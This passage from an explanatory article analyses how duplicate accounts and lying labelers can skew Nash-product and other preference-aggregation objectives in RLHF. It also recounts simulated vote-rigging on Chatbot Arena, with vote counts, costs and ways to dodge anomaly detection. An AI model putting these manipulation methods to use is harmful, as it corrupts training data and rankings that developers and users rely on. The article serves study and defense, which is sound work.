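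The copier's push weakens as their utility rises. Suppose the tenth person in the medication example has two identities and the referral has a probability of 0.1. Their entries push toward the referral with a strength of 2/0.1 = 20, against 9/0.9 = 10 from the other nine people. As training makes referrals more common, the copier's strength falls and the others' rises, until both equal 11 at a probability of about 0.18. Under the sum rule, the strengths would be 2 and 9 at every probability, so training would never move toward the referral.

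Dividing by the current gain causes trouble when a gain is close to zero, because one dissatisfied identity can then dominate the gradient. Adding a constant c to every utility avoids this. Zhong and colleagues add one that is larger than any reward could be in absolute value, and Ding and colleagues add 0.5 in their experiments. In the medication example, the constant changes the product to (1 − p + c)⁹ × (p + c)^k, and the probability of a referral becomes

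p = (k(1 + c) − 9c)/(k + 9)

or the nearest value between 0 and 1.

| Constant | 1 identity | 3 identities | 5 identities | 9 identities | 20 identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

A larger constant makes the product behave more like the sum. The first few copies then have no effect, but an attacker who can create more than nine identities gains more than under the pure product. An honest lone dissenter also loses their one-tenth share of the decision.

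The objective also determines whether an attacker needs extra accounts. In ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons, a person can gain influence by answering more questions under one name. In Zhong and colleagues' method, more answers from the same party make the estimate of its reward more accurate but don't change its exponent in the Nash product, so an attacker needs a new name to add another factor.

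Copies can also weaken the method's accuracy guarantees for everyone else. Zhong and colleagues assume that preferences vary enough across parties, which they measure with a ratio that must stay bounded. If two people have unrelated preferences of equal strength and one enters k times, this ratio is k.

### What developers use product objectives for

Most current uses of the Nash product in AI have no list of people for an attacker to join. Zhu and colleagues, for example, multiply only two quantities, the user's welfare and the model's, so a user who opened a second account would not add a third. They calculate both quantities with fixed formulas. Answer quality makes up half of the user's welfare, and response length and reasoning time make up the rest. The model's welfare combines answer quality, length and a score for game-theoretic reasoning.

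Other researchers apply bargaining to training criteria. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats each task a model learns as a player. At every training step, the players bargain over which way to move the parameters. A task's gain is how much the move improves its score, and the disagreement point is leaving the parameters unchanged. The method, Nash-MTL, maximizes the product of these gains. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a method for assigning credit within RLHF, likewise describes Nash bargaining as a way to allocate utility among interacting components.

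*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) included Nash-MTL among nine methods for training language models to be accurate, concise and clear. Results on math problems depended heavily on the model. With one small Qwen2.5 model, Nash-MTL improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, as did every other method that learned anything. With a small Qwen3 model, Nash-MTL improved all three.

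Zhong and colleagues combine many parties' preferences with a product, but their contribution is a set of statistical guarantees that assume known identities and honest answers. Ding and colleagues work with many simulated people, and their family of objectives includes the product. However, they use the objective to decide whose labels to buy, then train the model on an average over all comparisons. Their main experiments use other objectives from that family.

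Duplicate accounts would work somewhat differently from a weight in Ding and colleagues' system. If the developer gives one person a weight of 2, a label that improves the record of that person's preferences counts double. If the person instead has two accounts, a label bought for one does nothing for the other. The accounts have separate claims on the labeling budget, much like Thomson's agents who divide a payoff.

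### Criteria that count twice

A criterion can be counted twice even when no person can enter twice. In Zhu and colleagues' objective, answer quality and length appear in both factors. When the two welfares are equal, averaging the published weights gives each criterion's share of the total influence: 45% for answer quality, 20% for length, 20% for game-theoretic reasoning and 15% for reasoning time. Readers can check these shares because the weights are explicit, but the overlap is harder to see when a developer combines two reward models with different names that respond to nearly the same features of an answer.

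Lu and Jiang derive a condition that shows how duplicating a criterion can hurt other criteria when a developer adds up scores. To first order, training improves a criterion if its score has a positive covariance with the total, meaning that answers with a high total tend to do well on that criterion. Suppose accuracy has a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.6 with conciseness. If the total is accuracy plus conciseness, its covariance with accuracy is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so accuracy improves. If the developer includes conciseness twice, the covariance is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so accuracy gets worse.

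Nash-MTL reduces this effect but does not remove it. Suppose two criteria have perpendicular gradients and each step has a length of 1. The possible gains then form the quarter circle from the earlier example, so including the first criterion twice raises its gain from 0.707 to 0.816. Adding the gradients at equal length would raise it to 0.894.

Navon and colleagues assume that no gradient is a combination of the others, which rules out exact duplicates. But the product still has a maximum when two gradients are identical, and their two equal factors merge into one with an exponent of 2. Shamsian, Navon and colleagues solve the version with explicit weights in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023). With two criteria, duplicating one gives the same step as their method with weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

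Near-duplicates satisfy the assumption and still count twice. If we tilt the two copies' gradients slightly to either side of the original, while keeping them perpendicular to the other criterion's gradient, the best step does not change. The method cannot distinguish two versions of one criterion from two different criteria that happen to agree.

Nash-MTL differs from maximizing a product of final utilities in two ways. It measures gains afresh at each step, so a duplicated criterion's influence does not weaken as its score improves. It also takes only steps that improve every criterion to first order. In the medication example, any change helps one side and hurts the other, so training would stop at its starting point however many copies the tenth person had. This protection can fail in practice, as the loss of accuracy in Lu and Jiang's experiment shows.

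Shamsian and colleagues' method learns the weights during training by checking which ones improve a main task on held-out data. This could reduce the weight of a redundant criterion. It helps less with duplicate people, because a developer who wants to combine conflicting preferences has no main task to use for deciding how much each person should count.

### Labelers who lie and answers that repeat

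*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), studies a setting in which each labeler on a fixed list compares a fixed set of answers and may lie about their preferences. The researchers prove that labelers can gain by lying under both Zhong and colleagues' approach and the maximin method of Chakraborty and colleagues. In the worst case, a single liar can bring average welfare close to zero by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. But with ten labelers, any method that leaves them nothing to gain by lying achieves, in the worst case, no more than a tenth of the best possible average welfare.

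Their compromise is to estimate how much each labeler values each feature of an answer, take the median for each feature, and allow for uncertainty in the estimates. Under additional assumptions, labelers gain little by lying, and the resulting policy approaches the best one as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow.

Copies can still shift the median here, just as they can shift the median of people's favorite points on a line. Kleine Buening and colleagues also cite methods that tolerate a limited fraction of corrupted labels, but a copier's labels are genuine, and an open list doesn't limit the fraction a copier can supply.

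*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies duplicated answers. Standard reward fitting ranks answers by average win rate, as the Borda count does, so adding a near-copy of one answer can change the ranking. Suppose A beats B in 90% of comparisons, C beats A in 60%, and C beats B in 65%. The average win rate is 65% for A and 62.5% for C, so A ranks first. If the dataset also contains a near-copy of C, which people choose over C half the time, the averages fall to 56.7% for A and 58.3% for C. C now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

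Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard fitting is not robust to such near-copies but that a weighted version is. The weighted version gives less weight to answers that resemble others in the dataset. In a case study, they collected language models' preferences over answers to one prompt, with and without near-copies. The near-copies changed the standard reward function significantly more than the weighted one.

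The correction depends on the similarity between answers, not on who compared them. If one person uses five accounts to label the same varied set of answers, the answers are no more alike than before, so the weights stay the same. A developer would still have to group suspected duplicate accounts in a separate step.

### Fake votes on public leaderboards

The best measurements of how much one attacker can influence AI preference data come from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public votes. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many dishonest votes it would take to move a model up or down the ranking. The researchers worked offline, adding simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones. The simulated attacker recognized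 the target model's answers with 95% accuracy and voted only when that model seemed to be one of the two.

| Change in the target model's rank | Dishonest votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The 3,127 votes that put the fifth-ranked model first are about 0.2% of all votes. The attacker has to submit far more prompts than votes because the site picks the models at random. The researchers estimate that the attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defenses, with nearly all of that spent on learning to recognize the target model.

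*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) uses about 1.7 million past votes and finds that hundreds of new votes can be enough to raise a model's ranking. Its most efficient strategies include votes on matchups between other models. It tests several defenses and concludes that stronger ones are needed.

These are simulations, and the real site already had bot detection and usage limits. Its operators learned of the first attack in August 2024. When the results came out in January 2025, the operators said they knew of no actual attempts. They were also adding logins and tests to tell humans from bots.

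Such defenses make each account or vote more expensive. If each account could submit at most 100 prompts, for instance, an attacker who needs 206,000 prompts would have to run 2,060 accounts. With that many accounts, the attacker could manipulate a Nash product over accounts much more easily, because they would make up about two thirds of the entries on a list with 999 honest people.

A limit on votes per account would do little to protect the Nash product, because an account has an exponent of 1 whether it answers ten questions or a thousand. Requiring a minimum number of answers would be more useful, since an attacker would have to spend time on each account. Checking that each account belongs to a different person, for example with proof of personhood, would address the problem more directly.

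Another defense looks for users whose votes differ from the usual pattern. It catches careless attackers, but an attacker can avoid it by following the public ranking whenever the target model is absent. The researchers found that publishing a slightly altered ranking exposes attackers who do this, but makes the leaderboard less accurate. Unusual votes are reasonable grounds for suspicion when most people agree on which answers are better. In a survey about how an assistant should behave, the same test could flag people who honestly hold minority views. In the medication example, the tenth person's entry is the most unusual even before they make any copies.

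### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have entered one participant under several names in an AI system trained on a Nash product. A direct test could start with 50 simulated people whose true preferences the researchers know, and train the same language model four times:

1. Each person enters once.
2. One person enters five times, and each account answers the same questions.
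3. That person enters once, with an explicit weight of 5.
4. That person enters once with a weight of 1, but answers five times as many questions.

If copies affect training as the algebra predicts, the second and third models should behave alike, apart from differences caused by how accurately the system estimates the person's preferences. The fourth run measures the effect of better estimates alone, which researchers could otherwise mistake for extra bargaining power.

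The researchers should calculate everyone's gains from their true preferences, because the system's estimates may be wrong. With free mixing between behaviors and a fixed disagreement point, the copier's gain factor should be at most 50 × 5/54, or about 4.6. Repeating the test with several random seeds would show whether the effect exceeds the ordinary variation between training runs. Repeating it with the sum and maximin rules, and with different constants added to the utilities, would show how much the effect depends on the objective.

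A separate test would have to measure how hard it is to create and keep duplicate identities. With the operator's permission, researchers could try to open and maintain extra accounts on a real preference-collection platform and record the money and time spent on each account that the platform's checks miss. The leaderboard results come from a site open to anyone, so researchers would need another test for annotators whom a company hires and pays individually.
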